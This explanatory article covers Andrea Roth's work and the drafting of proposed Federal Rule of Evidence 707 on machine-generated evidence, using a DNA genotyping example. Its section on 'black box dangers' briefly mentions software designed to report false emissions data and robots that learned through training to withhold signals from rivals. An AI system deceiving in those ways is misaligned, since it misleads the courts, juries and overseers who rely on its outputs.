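# Andrea Roth and proposed Federal Rule of Evidence 707 on machine-generated evidence

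## How the federal rules treat a machine's conclusion

The Federal Rules of Evidence govern what evidence lawyers may present in U.S. federal courts. Congress enacted them in January 1975, according to the foreword of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Federal Rules of Evidence*, and many states model their own rules on them. Most of the rules assume that witnesses are people who swear an oath, sit where jurors can watch them and answer the other side's questions. Juries now also hear conclusions reached by software, such as a blood-alcohol level, a position on a map or a statistic about a DNA sample.

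Andrea Roth, a law professor at the University of California, Berkeley, argues that the federal rules of evidence let machines' conclusions reach juries with too little testing. Since 2023 she has made that argument to the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules, the group of judges, lawyers and officials who draft amendments to the rules. At present, what a party must show before a jury may rely on a machine's conclusion depends heavily on which witness presents it.

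### Two standards of proof

A party that offers evidence (the proponent) often has to prove something about it first, over the objection of the other side (the opponent). Rule 104 governs who judges that proof and how strictly. Under Rule 104(a), the judge decides whether a witness is qualified, whether a privilege exists and whether evidence is admissible, and may consider material that the jury could not see. Rule 104(a) doesn't state a standard of proof, but the Supreme Court held in *Bourjaily v. United States* (1987) that the proponent must persuade the judge that the fact is more likely than not true.

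Rule 104(b), which covers evidence whose relevance depends on another fact, is more lenient. In *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*, the committee's chair, Furman (2026), gives the example of a statement offered to show somebody's state of mind, which matters only if that person heard it. The proponent need only bring proof of that fact "sufficient to support a finding". In *Huddleston v. United States* (1988), the Supreme Court held that the judge asks only whether a jury could reasonably find the fact more likely than not.

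Suppose a judge has read the studies on a piece of software and thinks there is a 40 percent chance that it is reliable. If reliability is a Rule 104(a) question, she must keep the output from the jury. Under Rule 104(b), she would admit it despite her own estimate, because reasonable jurors might find the software reliable.

In May 2026 the Advisory Committee voted unanimously to seek public comment on amendments to Rule 104. The amendments would write the *Bourjaily* standard into Rule 104(a) and drop the concept of "conditional" relevance from Rule 104(b), but keep the lenient test for relevance.

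### A DNA report with an expert on the stand

Take a constructed example. Police swab the grip of a pistol and find a mixture of DNA from three people, too faint and tangled for an analyst to separate by eye. The laboratory feeds the data to a probabilistic genotyping program, which reports a likelihood ratio of one million for the defendant. The ratio compares two probabilities:

likelihood ratio = (probability of this mixture if the defendant contributed) ÷ (probability of this mixture if he did not)

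The odds that his DNA is on the pistol are the ratio of one million multiplied by the odds based on the rest of the evidence. If the other evidence puts the odds at 1,000 to 1 against him having contributed, the report changes them to 1,000 to 1 in favor. If only a search of a huge database connects him to the case, and the starting odds are 10 million to 1 against, they are still 10 to 1 against afterwards. A juror who hears "one million" without explanation can easily mistake it for the odds that his DNA is on the pistol.

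The prosecution calls a DNA analyst as its expert. Her testimony easily meets the relevance standard in Rule 401, because it only has to make a fact that matters to the case more or less probable. Under Rule 402, relevant evidence is admissible unless another rule or law excludes it.

The hearsay rule generally bars an out-of-court statement that a party offers to prove the truth of what it asserts, because nobody can cross-examine the absent speaker. But the rules define the speaker, or "declarant", as a person, which excludes a program. Roth's 2017 *Yale Law Journal* article *Machine Testimony* describes a period from the 1970s to the early 2000s in which many courts still treated computer-generated records as hearsay. In 1983 a Louisiana court distinguished a printout of what people typed into a computer, which repeats human statements, from the product of the computer's own internal operations,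 which does not. In 2015 a federal appeals court conceded that a digital pin on a Google Earth map was a "clear assertion" but held that it was not hearsay. The court treated any doubts about the pin's reliability as a matter for authentication or judicial notice. The hearsay rule therefore does not bar the likelihood ratio, although it might bar a technician's written remarks in the same file.

The real test comes with expert testimony. The U.S. Code's *Rule 702. Testimony by Expert Witnesses* (2023) applies to a witness whom "knowledge, skill, experience, training, or education" qualifies as an expert. The proponent must show the judge that four things are more likely than not true. For the pistol they would work out roughly as follows:

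- **702(a):** The expert's specialized knowledge will help the jury understand the evidence or decide a disputed fact. Few jurors can interpret a likelihood ratio unaided, so this is easy.
- **702(b):** The testimony rests on sufficient facts or data. The judge can ask whether the swab yielded enough DNA for the program to work with.
- **702(c):** The testimony is the product of reliable principles and methods. The prosecution would point to validation studies, in which researchers run the program on mixtures whose contributors they already know.
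- **702(d):** The expert's opinion reflects a reliable application of those methods to the case. Did the laboratory have good grounds for telling the program to assume three contributors, and did the studies cover mixtures this faint?

Lawyers call this check *Daubert* scrutiny, after a 1993 Supreme Court decision. A 2023 amendment added the words "more likely than not" because many courts had been leaving these requirements to the jury, as questions of how much weight the testimony deserved, when the judge should have decided them under Rule 104(a).

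When Roth surveyed the litigation in 2017, courts had almost always admitted the results of genotyping programs over the defense's objection. Even when the evidence comes in, *Daubert* scrutiny forces the prosecution to produce its studies and defend them before the jury hears the result. Afterwards, the defense can question a witness who ought to know the answers.

### The same report without the expert

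Suppose now that the prosecution doesn't call the analyst, and instead calls the police officer who loaded the file and printed the result. In a memorandum in the Advisory Committee's packet of testimony, *Hearing on Proposed Amendments to Rule 609 and new Rule 707* (2026), the American Civil Liberties Union says that something similar often happens in criminal cases, where officers who don't know how a tool works testify that they used it as they were trained to.

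The report is as relevant as before, and it still has no declarant. The two routes differ under Rule 702, because its four requirements apply to the testimony of an expert witness and the officer is a lay witness, meaning one who does not testify as an expert. Roth told the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules that a machine's conclusion offered this way is not subject to Rule 702. Furman, writing for the committee, is more guarded and calls the rule "not clearly applicable". On either reading, no text requires the judge to ask the questions under Rule 702(b), (c) and (d).

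That leaves authentication, which means showing that an item is what its proponent claims. Rule 901(a) sets the lenient standard, proof sufficient to support a finding. Rule 901(b) lists ways to meet it, and the ninth is to describe the process or system behind the item and show that it "produces an accurate result" (U.S. Code, 2011). This touches on reliability, but it is enough that a reasonable juror could find the program accurate, even if the judge is not persuaded. The officer might testify that the laboratory uses the program every day and that he has never known it to be wrong. A strict judge could find that testimony too thin, but a more lenient one could let the jury hear the number one million even though nobody in the courtroom could explain it.

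Since 2017 the prosecution may not need the officer either. Rule 902(13) accepts a qualified person's written certification, in place of live testimony, for a record from an electronic process or system "that produces an accurate result". In the example, an employee of the software company could sign the certification. The proponent must give the other side notice. *Judicature*'s article *How Two New Rules for Self-Authentication Will Save You Time and Money* describes the rule as a cross between Rule 901(b)(9) and the certificates that businesses already used for their records. A commentary posted by the Colorado Judicial Branch warns that showing such a certificate to the jury may raise a problem under the Confrontation Clause, the constitutional right of a criminal defendant to face the witnesses against him. That objection concerns the signer's statement and does not make the program's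 output hearsay.

A court can also get past these obstacles under Rule 201, which lets it take judicial notice of a fact, accepting it without proof because nobody can reasonably dispute it. Roth would admit ordinary Google Earth data or a digital thermometer reading this way. Genotyping software is a poor fit for the rule because its results can reasonably be disputed. Roth recounts a New York murder case in which two programs gave contradictory results from the same DNA data.

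The defense has three possible objections on the second route. It can invoke Rule 701, which bars lay witnesses from giving opinions based on specialized knowledge, but the officer reads out a printout without offering an opinion of his own, and a certificate is not a lay witness. It can ask the judge to exclude the report under Rule 403 as more prejudicial than informative, but that rule favors admission. It can also cite the committee note to Rule 902(13). Committee notes are the official commentary printed with each rule, and they guide judges but are not part of the rule's text. This note leaves the opponent free to object that certified information is unreliable, but it gives no standard for ruling on the objection when Rule 702 does not apply.

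Some judges have filled this gap by requiring proof of reliability for authentication. In *State v. Swinton* (2004), Connecticut's highest court applied reliability requirements like those for human experts to the authentication of a computer simulation. *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)*, an essay in the *Texas Law Review*'s online edition, collects the federal opinions between January 2020 and April 2026 that discuss authentication under the rule. There were only nineteen, and the proponent had relied on the rule in just two. Several courts nonetheless demanded proof of accuracy as part of authentication. A judge in New York, for instance, declined to admit spreadsheets of decrypted messages because the government's certificate did nothing to establish their "origins or reliability". A treatise cited in the essay goes further and would require the signer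 of a certificate to qualify as an expert whenever vouching for accuracy takes technical knowledge.

So a defendant may well get some scrutiny of the machine's conclusion even without an expert in the case, but that depends on the judge. Roth knows of no case law that requires a judge to apply *Daubert* when no human expert uses the software as a method. Nineteen written opinions, nearly all about ordinary digital records, are too few to show what judges would usually do with a program like the one in the example.

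### Wording from 1968

Edward Imwinkelried, an evidence scholar whose work the *Texas Law Review* essay discusses, calls Rule 901(b)(9) "an apple among oranges". The authentication rules around it help a court identify a particular letter, voice or photograph, while this one concerns whether a process that can produce any number of items gives accurate results. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules broadly agrees, and its *Report to the Standing Committee* (2025) treats machine learning as a problem of reliability, not authenticity.

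Roth traced the wording to December 1968, when an earlier committee was finishing the first draft of the federal rules. She argues that its members were thinking of computerized business records. All the cases cited in their note to the provision date from the 1960s and involve commercial tabulating or accounting machines. The note, which Justia reproduces, is slightly broader, giving X-rays as the familiar example and listing the computer among "more recent developments". Either way, the drafters were thinking of machines that recorded, sorted and added, decades before software could weigh competing explanations of a DNA mixture.

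The minutes of the Advisory Committee for the Rules of Evidence (1968) record that Charles Joiner, a law school dean, proposed requiring the proponent to offer a knowledgeable person's description of the process "together with the opinion of an expert witness" that the result fairly represented the facts. That version would have ruled out relying on the officer or the certificate. Judge Jack Weinstein suggested replacing the knowledgeable person's testimony with the word "evidence" and adding "accurate" before "result". The chairman then read out a shorter version that included both changes but no expert, and the committee approved it. The minutes give no reason for the omission, which may have been deliberate or a by-product of tidying the sentence, so it cannot safely be read as a decision that machines need no expert.

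### How a federal rule changes

Amending the Federal Rules of Evidence is slow. The Advisory Committee's Reporter, the law professor Daniel Capra, prepares a draft rule and note, which the members debate at their spring and fall meetings. If they approve it, the draft goes to the Committee on Rules of Practice and Procedure, known as the Standing Committee, which decides whether to publish it. The public then has about six months to comment. After reading the comments, the Advisory Committee may drop the draft, revise it or recommend it for final approval. A substantially revised draft must be published again. A recommended draft needs the approval of the Standing Committee, the Judicial Conference (the federal judiciary's policy-making body) and the Supreme Court, which sends it to Congress. Unless Congress blocks it, the rule takes effect, normally on December 1. At the May 2026 meeting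 Furman noted that even a draft published that summer could not take effect before December 2028. Work before publication takes more time. The 2023 amendment to Rule 702 took six years, as Capra (2024) recounts in *The 2023 Amendment to Federal Rule of Evidence 702*, and its main effect was to put into the rule's text a standard of proof that the Supreme Court had announced in 1987.

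## Roth's argument and the reforms she proposed

Roth was a public defender in Washington, D.C., for nine years before she became a law professor, and most of her examples come from criminal trials. In her 2017 article *Machine Testimony*, she argued that a machine's conclusion is often more like a witness's statement than a physical object, and that the law should give juries ways to test it comparable to those they have for testing witnesses.

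### Why a machine's output resembles testimony

Roth argues that jurors need a way to judge how far to believe many machines, just as they do with human witnesses. If police say they found a bloodstained knife in a defendant's purse, somebody may have to testify that the knife in court is the same one, but jurors can then look at it and draw their own conclusions. When they hear a witness's account, they can reason well and still reach the wrong conclusion, because the witness may have lied or misremembered. Similarly, a breath-alcohol reading of 0.15 is useful only if the machine is credible, and nobody can tell that by looking at the printout.

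Roth's argument covers machine output that a party offers as true, whether it comes from a pendulum clock or a genotyping program, though the clock may need very little testing. It does not cover email systems, which merely pass on what a person wrote, or laboratory equipment that is only a tool an analyst uses in a test.

Some defendants have argued that the programmer is the real speaker behind a machine's output, so the hearsay rule should exclude the output unless the programmer testifies. Roth rejects this argument because a programmer who designs a machine to report events has not witnessed those events. A federal appeals court made a similar point about technicians who ran a blood test, saying they could only refer to the data the machine had printed. Roth compares the programmer to the professor who supervised an expert's doctorate, because the opinion is still the expert's even though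 the professor influenced it.

Another objection is that machines don't think and can't intend to lie. Roth replies that credibility is a legal concept whose purpose is to help juries reach accurate verdicts, so it doesn't matter whether the machine has a mind. This seems right, but her case then depends on whether machines mislead juries often enough, and in ways jurors can't detect, to justify special rules.

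Roth credits others with parts of the idea. Richard Friedman, another evidence scholar, had noted in 1987 that thermometers and radar guns could count as non-human witnesses, and Edward Imwinkelried had written about the need to examine source code, the instructions programmers write. Her contribution was to work out systematically what can go wrong with machine-generated evidence and what the law might do about it.

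### How a machine can mislead

Evidence scholars traditionally worry that an absent speaker may have been insincere, unclear, forgetful or mistaken about what she saw. Roth describes three corresponding "black box dangers" for machines. People can cause these dangers when designing, setting up or operating a machine, and some arise in the machine itself.

The first is falsehood by design, as when Volkswagen engineers programmed diesel cars to report misleading emissions figures during pollution tests. Training can also produce deception that nobody intended. In one experiment, robots competing for food learned to suppress signals that would have led other robots to it.

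The second danger is unclear output. A working thermometer can mislead a jury if its operator placed it in front of an air duct and a lawyer presents the reading as the temperature of the room. A machine's designer can cause a similar problem. If a diagnostic program reports that a man "most likely" had a certain disease, jurors can't tell how much doubt the phrase allows for.

The third is analytical error. In Queensland, Australia, a coding mistake in a genotyping program altered the reported statistics in several criminal cases, though generally by no more than a factor of ten. A wrong input can also distort a result, as when alcohol left in a driver's mouth raises a breath test reading. Even without a mistake, programmers have to make debatable choices, such as how much contamination to allow for in a DNA sample.

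An error of a factor of ten would seldom matter to a likelihood ratio of one million, but a larger error could, and Roth has spoken of ratios that may be off by a factor of 100. In the pistol example, a ratio of one million changed the odds from 1,000 to 1 against the defendant having contributed to 1,000 to 1 in favor. If the program should have reported 10,000, the odds in favor are only 10 to 1, which leaves about a 9 percent chance that the DNA is not his.

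Validation studies may not catch such an error. They can show how often the program wrongly includes somebody, but researchers have no known correct ratio for a particular mixture to compare with the reported one. Roth adds that researchers often test programs under ideal conditions, while laboratories rely on them most for the degraded or complex samples that human analysts struggle to interpret.

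### Safeguards in place of cross-examination

Roth opposes a rule that would exclude risky machine output altogether, much as the hearsay rule excludes statements by absent people. Courts turned to machines partly because human witnesses are so fallible, and she thinks the hearsay rule already keeps out too much useful evidence. She would rather give jurors the information they need to judge the output.

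Some of Roth's safeguards apply long before a trial. California requires technicians to watch a subject for at least fifteen minutes before a breath test, in case a belch or vomiting brings alcohol into the mouth. Roth suggests that states might similarly require the makers of forensic software to follow the software industry's standards for design and testing. An expert who reviewed the code of the Alcotest 7110, a breath-testing machine used in New Jersey, documented 19,500 errors and believed that nine could affect a reading. A court declined to exclude the results, partly because the expert could not say with reasonable certainty that any reading had been false. The state's supreme court nonetheless ordered changes to the program.

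Roth would let the opponent run the program before trial with different assumptions, much as a lawyer puts hypothetical questions to a human expert. The opponent could also see earlier output and, where necessary, the source code. The judge would hold a reliability hearing that covered both the software and the scientific method behind it. At trial, the opponent could show the jury inconsistent results or evidence that the machine's makers were biased, and in some cases the programmer or operator would have to testify. Judges might also warn jurors about certain machines or require other evidence to support a machine's results. In criminal cases, Roth argues, the Confrontation Clause may give defendants a right to meaningfully challenge software used to accuse them.

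### Other sources that nobody can cross-examine

By 2023 Roth was using machines to illustrate a wider problem. In her *Vanderbilt Law Review* essay *How Machines Reveal the Gaps in Evidence Law*, she argued that evidence law relies too much on cross-examination and neglects sources whose flaws cross-examination can't expose. Besides machines, these sources include animals, such as a dog that signals that drugs are present, and people whose out-of-court statements reach the jury through an exception to the hearsay rule.

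The essay extends the criticism to some witnesses who do come to court, including eyewitnesses who identify a suspect and experts who use a testable method. An eyewitness may be sincere and still have picked the wrong man, and facts about how the police ran the lineup may then be more useful than an hour of questioning. The wider claim makes Roth's position more consistent, since she is asking for better testing of people as well as machines, but it also requires a much larger reform than a rule about software.

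### The amendments she requested in October 2023

The Advisory Committee invited several evidence scholars to propose amendments at its meeting in Minneapolis on October 27, 2023. Some proposals were unrelated to machines, such as Jeffrey Bellin's proposal to abolish the rule that lets lawyers discredit witnesses with their past convictions. Roth, who joined remotely, presented her suggestions as options for problems she expected the committee to face within one to five years.

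In her written submission, included in the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules' *Agenda for Committee Meeting* (2023), Roth complains that a machine's output faces almost no reliability test when no expert testifies. Even when an expert does, judges depend largely on validation studies, often conducted by the software's maker. The opponent also has no right to impeach a machine (attack its credibility), as he could a person. The *Fordham Law Review* published the wording of her amendments in 2024 with a transcript of the meeting, *Discussion on Scholars' Suggestions for Amendments and Issues Raised by Artificial Intelligence*.

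Roth's main proposal was to extend Rule 702 to output that would fall under the rule "if testified to by a human witness". The judge would have to find it more likely than not that the output met requirements much like those for a human expert's opinion. She would also require that the opponent have reasonable access to the inputs and data, and that the system have proved reliable "under circumstances or conditions substantially similar to those in the case". For the pistol, studies of clean samples from two people would not be enough to support a result from a faint mixture of three. Her proposal would exempt "basic scientific instruments and tools" because courts have long experience with devices such as thermometers and barometers.

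She also proposed an addition to Rule 806, which lets a party impeach an absent person whose hearsay statement the jury has heard. Under her wording, a machine's accuracy "may be attacked, and then supported, by any evidence" that would be admissible if a person had made the same statement. The judge could also admit the machine's inconsistent or false output from other occasions. Roth told the members that judges do not always let juries hear about error rates.

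Her most demanding proposal concerned authentication. She would have replaced "accurate" with "reliable" in Rule 901(b)(9) and required the proponent to show all of the following, except for basic instruments:

- The opponent had fair access to the system before trial.
- In a criminal case, the proponent disclosed any earlier output that the Jencks Act would cover if the system were a human witness. That law makes federal prosecutors hand over their witnesses' earlier statements.
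- A financially independent body tested the system under conditions substantially similar to those in the case and found it accurate.
- Independent researchers can obtain access to the system, or a license, in order to audit it.
- The source code is public, or the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, has access to it.
- In a criminal case, the proponent did not claim a trade secret to withhold the system or its source code.

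A certificate under Rule 902(13) would have had to show the same things. The conditions on outside access address a complaint Roth made in her submission about TrueAllele and STRmix, the two genotyping programs that produced different results in the New York murder case. According to Roth, TrueAllele's maker refuses to license the program to independent researchers, and STRmix's maker sets terms that no researcher who wants to publish could accept. She suggested that NIST could hold confidential code much as the Food and Drug Administration holds drug companies' secrets.

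Roth told the committee that she was not asking companies to show their source code to the other side. But her final condition comes close to doing so in criminal cases, because a prosecutor who withheld the code as a trade secret could not authenticate the evidence this way.

The submission's one request about human speakers would require a party offering hearsay to disclose what the absent speaker had previously said on the same subject. This would extend the idea behind the Jencks Act to people who never come to court.

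### The committee's questions

John Siffert, a lawyer on the committee, thought the essential test was whether somebody else could reproduce the output, and he worried that AI systems change as they learn. He suggested requiring records of which version produced a result. Roth agreed that proponents should have to disclose what others need to replicate the output, especially in criminal trials.

James Cooney, another lawyer, pointed out that replicating a result does not show that it is correct. One program can give the same answer every time while another, using slightly different assumptions, consistently gives the opposite answer. Capra, the committee's Reporter, asked how this differed from two human experts who start from different assumptions and are both allowed to testify. Cooney answered that with machines there may be no live witness. That is a good answer when a police officer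 reads out a printout, but Capra's comparison is still relevant when an expert testifies and can explain the assumptions. Roth added that some programs produce different likelihood ratios on repeated runs of the same sample, and that defendants have asked for the earlier runs without success.

Judge Valerie Caproni described cases in which the defense had trouble getting the source code and there was too little DNA to test twice. She said this left the defendant facing "incredibly powerful" evidence that he could not rebut. Roth replied that a second program does not always need more DNA, since both programs in the New York case had used the same laboratory data. But she agreed that a defendant who can't repeat the test has an even greater need for information about the first test.

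Roth's more modest suggestion was to revise only the committee notes, to tell judges that reliability hearings and impeachment should cover machines. Capra and Daniel Coquillette explained that the rulemakers do not change a note without changing the rule's text. Many lawyers read only the text, and Congress had objected in 1988 that committees were putting policy decisions in notes, where they escaped review.

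### What Grimm, Grossman and Wexler added

Paul Grimm, a former federal judge who teaches at Duke, and Maura Grossman, a professor at the University of Waterloo, spoke after Roth at the Minneapolis meeting and also wanted stricter treatment of machine output. The committee knows them best for their warnings about deepfakes, which are convincing fake recordings or images made with AI, but they had also published a long article on AI as evidence with Gordon Cormack in 2021. Like Roth, they proposed replacing "accurate" with "reliable" in Rule 901(b)(9). If the proponent conceded that AI had generated an item, or the opponent gave factual grounds for suspecting it, the proponent would also have to describe the software and show that it had produced reliable results in that instance.

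Grimm gave the example of a facial recognition program trained on pictures of white men. It might identify white men reliably but not anyone else, so general claims about its accuracy would not be enough. His point is close to Roth's demand for testing under similar conditions. The main difference is that Grimm and Grossman relied on the authentication rules, which have a lenient standard of proof, while Roth's amendment to Rule 702 would apply a stricter one.

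The committee took up both sets of proposals in Washington on April 19, 2024, at a meeting where eight invited experts discussed AI. The panel included Roth, three NIST computer scientists, and Rebecca Wexler, a Berkeley colleague of Roth's who studies trade secrets and criminal evidence. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules' *Agenda for Committee Meeting* (2024) includes a memorandum in which Capra assessed the proposals, along with comments he had asked Wexler to write.

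By then Grimm and Grossman had revised their text to require "valid and reliable" results and had added a separate rule for deepfakes. Under the second rule, if the opponent showed that an electronic item was more likely than not fabricated or altered, the judge would exclude it unless its value as proof outweighed its prejudicial effect. Wexler broadly supported both proposals but asked why they should cover only AI or electronic evidence. She noted that an ordinary hand-written program can also fail unexpectedly, perhaps once in a hundred runs on the same data. She also saw no evidence that deepfake photographs are harder to detect than forged notes.

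Grimm and Grossman replied that anyone can make a deepfake for free in under ten minutes, and that laypeople can no longer recognize one. This supports a special rule on forgery, but it doesn't address Wexler's point about unreliable programs, which applies whether or not a program uses AI. Roth's amendments already reflected that point by covering the output of any "process or system" except basic instruments.

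### The Reporter's response

Capra thought both sets of proposals aimed to "apply Daubert-like requirements to machine learning evidence". He was cautious about acting on either. Courts had only begun to decide AI cases, and he thought it sensible to watch them for at least a year. The members had already worried that a detailed rule might be outdated before it took effect and that a general one might add little to the existing rules.

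He found most of Roth's authentication conditions misplaced. He wrote that access to a system and its earlier output might be useful, but it was unclear how they related to authenticity, and they might belong in the rules of civil or criminal procedure. He thought changes to Rule 901(b)(9) would be unnecessary if a new rule required judges to examine a machine's reliability, and he understood Roth to be offering them mainly as a fallback. On impeachment, he observed that a machine has no criminal record and no character for truthfulness, although an opponent could point to inconsistent output or biased data. He thought a rule on the subject would be a good idea eventually.

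Capra was more receptive to the change to Rule 702. He agreed that there might be a gap, since "it is a stretch, to say the least," to call a machine's output the opinion of an expert witness. But the judiciary had amended Rule 702 only months earlier, and he considered it bad practice to keep altering the same rule. He therefore sketched an alternative, a separate Rule 707 titled "Machine-generated Evidence". It would cover machine output that "would be subject to Rule 702 if testified to by a human witness" and require the court to find that the output met Rule 702's requirements.

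The opening words are Roth's, except that "Rule 702" replaces her reference to "part (1)" of the amended rule. Capra left her additions about access and similar conditions out of the text. He suggested that the committee note could say that the opponent must get reasonable access to the inputs and data, and that the rule does not cover simple devices such as blood pressure monitors.

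## The committee's drafts of Rule 707 and what they share with Roth's proposals

The committee kept Capra's idea of a separate rule. It worked on a draft in November 2024, and in May 2025 it voted 8 to 1 to seek public comment. The Standing Committee agreed in June, and the draft was published that August. Furman later explained that publication created no presumption that the rule would go forward. The members wanted help sharpening the text and deciding whether they needed a rule.

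### Why the committee wanted a separate rule

The committee was mainly concerned that a party could avoid Rule 702 by leaving out the expert, as the prosecution may do with the DNA analyst in the pistol example. The committee wrote in its draft note that "it cannot be that a proponent can evade the reliability requirements" in this way. Capra added, in an April memorandum for the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), that no federal rule requires all evidence to be reliable. The rules give special treatment to hearsay and expert testimony, and a machine's conclusion offered without an expert is neither.

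Capra compared Rule 707 to a road sign that reads "Go Back". He hoped it would lead parties to call an expert, in which case Rule 702 would apply and Rule 707 would rarely matter.

One of Capra's examples of current practice is *United States v. Gafford* (2025), the prosecution of a mail carrier. A woman whose mail had not arrived put an Apple AirTag, a small tracking device, in an envelope addressed to her own home and followed it to the defendant's house. She could not explain how the device worked, but she had tested it by first mailing it to her brother. A federal appeals court found her testimony sufficient under Rule 901(b)(9). Capra thought it was sufficient only because that rule's standard is so low. The case shows how little proof a court may require, but neither Capra nor Roth, who also cites it, suggests that the AirTag was wrong.

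The committee shared Capra's reluctance to amend Rule 702 again so soon. According to Furman, the members also thought a subdivision about machines would be too specific for a rule that applies to every kind of expert, and too hard to draft.

### The text published in 2025

The published rule has only two sentences, which work as follows:

- **"When machine-generated evidence is offered":** The draft does not define this term. Read alone, it would cover an email.
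- **"without an expert witness":** The rule applies when a police officer presents the printout, or when a certificate takes the place of a witness.
- **"would be subject to Rule 702 if testified to by a witness":** This condition sets the real limit. Only an expert could testify to a likelihood ratio for the DNA on the pistol, so the rule covers the program's ratio. It does not cover a dashcam video, which merely records what happened.
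- **"only if it satisfies the requirements of Rule 702(a)-(d)":** Before admitting the evidence, the judge must examine the data, the method and its application to the case before the jury hears the result.
- **"does not apply to the output of simple scientific instruments":** The note's examples are a mercury thermometer, a digital thermometer and an electronic scale.

William Carlucci, a lawyer who submitted testimony to the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules, noticed that draft Rule 707's reference to Rule 702(a)-(d) omits the opening words of Rule 702, which include "more likely than not". The committee note does refer to a preponderance of the evidence, which means the same thing, and *Bourjaily* also supports that standard. Some lawyers argue that every new evidence rule must now state the standard explicitly to avoid doubt. The committee's proposed amendment to Rule 104(a) would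 make that unnecessary.

Under the note, judges should consider whether a system's training data represent the population in the case and whether anyone has validated the system in similar circumstances. They should usually exclude a result if nobody can explain how the system reached it, although validation studies showing a low error rate may overcome the problem. Output that satisfies Rule 707 automatically meets the accuracy requirement in Rule 901(b)(9), but the reverse is not true. A certificate under Rule 902(13) would no longer be enough.

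In November 2025, before any comments had arrived, the committee tentatively expanded the note, predicting that parties will find the standards difficult, and sometimes impossible, to meet without expert testimony. Siffert, the committee member who had raised reproducibility in 2023, explained another addition in an article included in the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules' 2026 agenda book. The rule's text did not address what happens after the judge admits the output, when there may be no expert to cross-examine in front of the jury. In the expanded note, the committee therefore suggested telling jurors that machines make errors and that they should not assume output is reliable, or unreliable, because a machine produced it.

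### Roth's testimony in January 2026

Roth was one of thirteen witnesses at an online hearing on January 29, 2026, where each had ten minutes, including questions (Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules, *Transcript of Proceedings*, 2026). Many lawyers feared that Rule 707 would create a new way to introduce machine output without an expert. Roth answered in her written testimony to the committee that the existing rules already allow this, even for a Fitbit reading or an answer from ChatGPT, and that Rule 707 would add a further requirement.

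Roth argued that parties could easily drop the expert because many experts understand their software only in general terms. In *United States v. Daniels* (2023), federal prosecutors in California tried to use a lay witness to introduce results from Cellebrite, a program that copies data from phones. An FBI examiner had stated in an affidavit that a user needed about five minutes of instruction and that "the software does all the work". The judge did not allow the lay testimony. Roth thought another judge might allow it, or that prosecutors might use a certificate next time.

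Prosecutors tried this in *Daniels*, but the judge stopped them under the existing rules. Roth conceded that such attempts are rare and that the rule is "somewhat anticipatory". She told the committee that a modified Rule 707 would be a significant improvement on current law, but that waiting 12 to 24 months would also be reasonable. Publication had drawn lawyers' attention to the problem, and the committee could watch what happened in the courts.

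Another witness, Christina Cambo, worried about Rule 703, which lets experts base opinions on material that is not itself admissible. She suggested that a radiologist could bypass Rule 707 by relying on an AI diagnostic tool. According to a summary by the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules, Roth replied in a later written comment that Rule 703 does not make the tool's output admissible. The radiologist's reliance on the tool would also have to satisfy Rule 702.

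In the same comment she rejected the argument that Rule 707 would make litigation more expensive. She wrote that lawyers already fight over access to software when an expert relies on it, and that the rule would only preserve that level of scrutiny when the expert is absent. This is a good answer for parties who already call experts, but those who now do without one would face a new expense, which is supposed to discourage them from leaving the expert out.

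Roth also wanted changes to the draft. She thought lawyers would argue endlessly about which instruments are "simple". A digital thermometer is complicated inside, while a genotyping program might count as simple because it uses well-known statistics. She preferred "computer-generated conclusion" to "machine-generated evidence" but advised against "opinion", because a party could claim that only people have opinions.

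### The redraft of May 2026

Capra prepared three redrafts for the committee's May 7, 2026, meeting. The strictest required an expert both at the judge's reliability hearing and at trial, where the other side could cross-examine her. Capra said this would turn Rule 707 into Rule 702. Another required an expert only at the hearing. The members preferred the most flexible version, which "ordinarily requires" an expert at the hearing but lets the judge rely on other proof in "exceptional circumstances".

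The exception reflects Capra's view that good testing might establish reliability without an expert. An article he excerpted for the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules uses a comparison from the AI researchers Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, who ask whether people would rather trust an untested aircraft with a detailed explanation of why it is safe, or one that has no such explanation but has flown safely a hundred times. The comparison supports relying on test results, but someone must still judge whether the tests resemble the case at hand, and that judgment may well take an expert when the evidence is a faint mixture of three people's DNA.

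An expert who testifies at the hearing does not have to testify before the jury. In the pistol case, the prosecution could call the analyst to satisfy the judge and then present the likelihood ratio through the police officer. The defense would have questioned the analyst, but the jury would not have heard her answers.

The redraft also requires a party to give reasonable notice before offering the evidence. The table compares the redraft with the changes Roth sought or supported in her testimony.

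| Roth's position | The May 2026 redraft | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Restate Rule 702's tests without "knowledge" and "testimony" | Rule 707(a) lists the four tests without either word | Adopted |
| Delete "simple scientific instruments" and rely on judicial notice | The phrase is gone, and Rule 707(d) exempts facts that "may be judicially noticed" | Adopted |
| Consider independent evaluation and whether research licenses are "meaningfully available" | The note lists evaluation "by entities independent of the developer" and "meaningfully available research licenses" | Adopted in the note |
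| Consider whether the parties received disclosure like that for a human expert | The note lists "information analogous to that which would be disclosed" for a human expert | Adopted in the note |
| Require an expert, but remind judges that the expert's assurance is not enough | An expert is ordinarily necessary at the hearing but not at trial; the note contains no such reminder | Partly adopted |
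| Call the evidence a "computer-generated conclusion" | The rule covers "a product of artificial intelligence" | Not adopted |
| Make clear that a jury instruction is no substitute for scrutiny | The note recommends an instruction without adding this point | Not adopted |

Roth obtained the provisions on independent evaluation and disclosure in a mild form. In 2023 she wanted outside testing and access to be conditions of authentication. By 2026 she was asking only that judges consider them, and she stressed that the provisions were "not disclosure requirements". So a judge could admit the likelihood ratio even if the software's maker refused to license the program to researchers, although the refusal would count against admission.

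The new note also mentions that an opponent might discredit output by showing earlier inconsistencies, "akin to Rule 806". This resembles Roth's 2023 impeachment proposal, but the note raises it only as a possibility. The suggested jury instruction would still tell jurors not to assume that output is reliable because it came from a machine, but it no longer cautions them against assuming that it is unreliable for that reason.

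### Would the redraft cover probabilistic genotyping?

Roth wanted the rule to cover complex software whether or not it learns from data. Genotyping programs are her main example of software that does not learn but still needs *Daubert* scrutiny. The redraft covers only artificial intelligence, which it defines as a machine-based system that can, for objectives set by people, "make predictions, recommendations or decisions influencing real or virtual environments". The definition comes from the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020.

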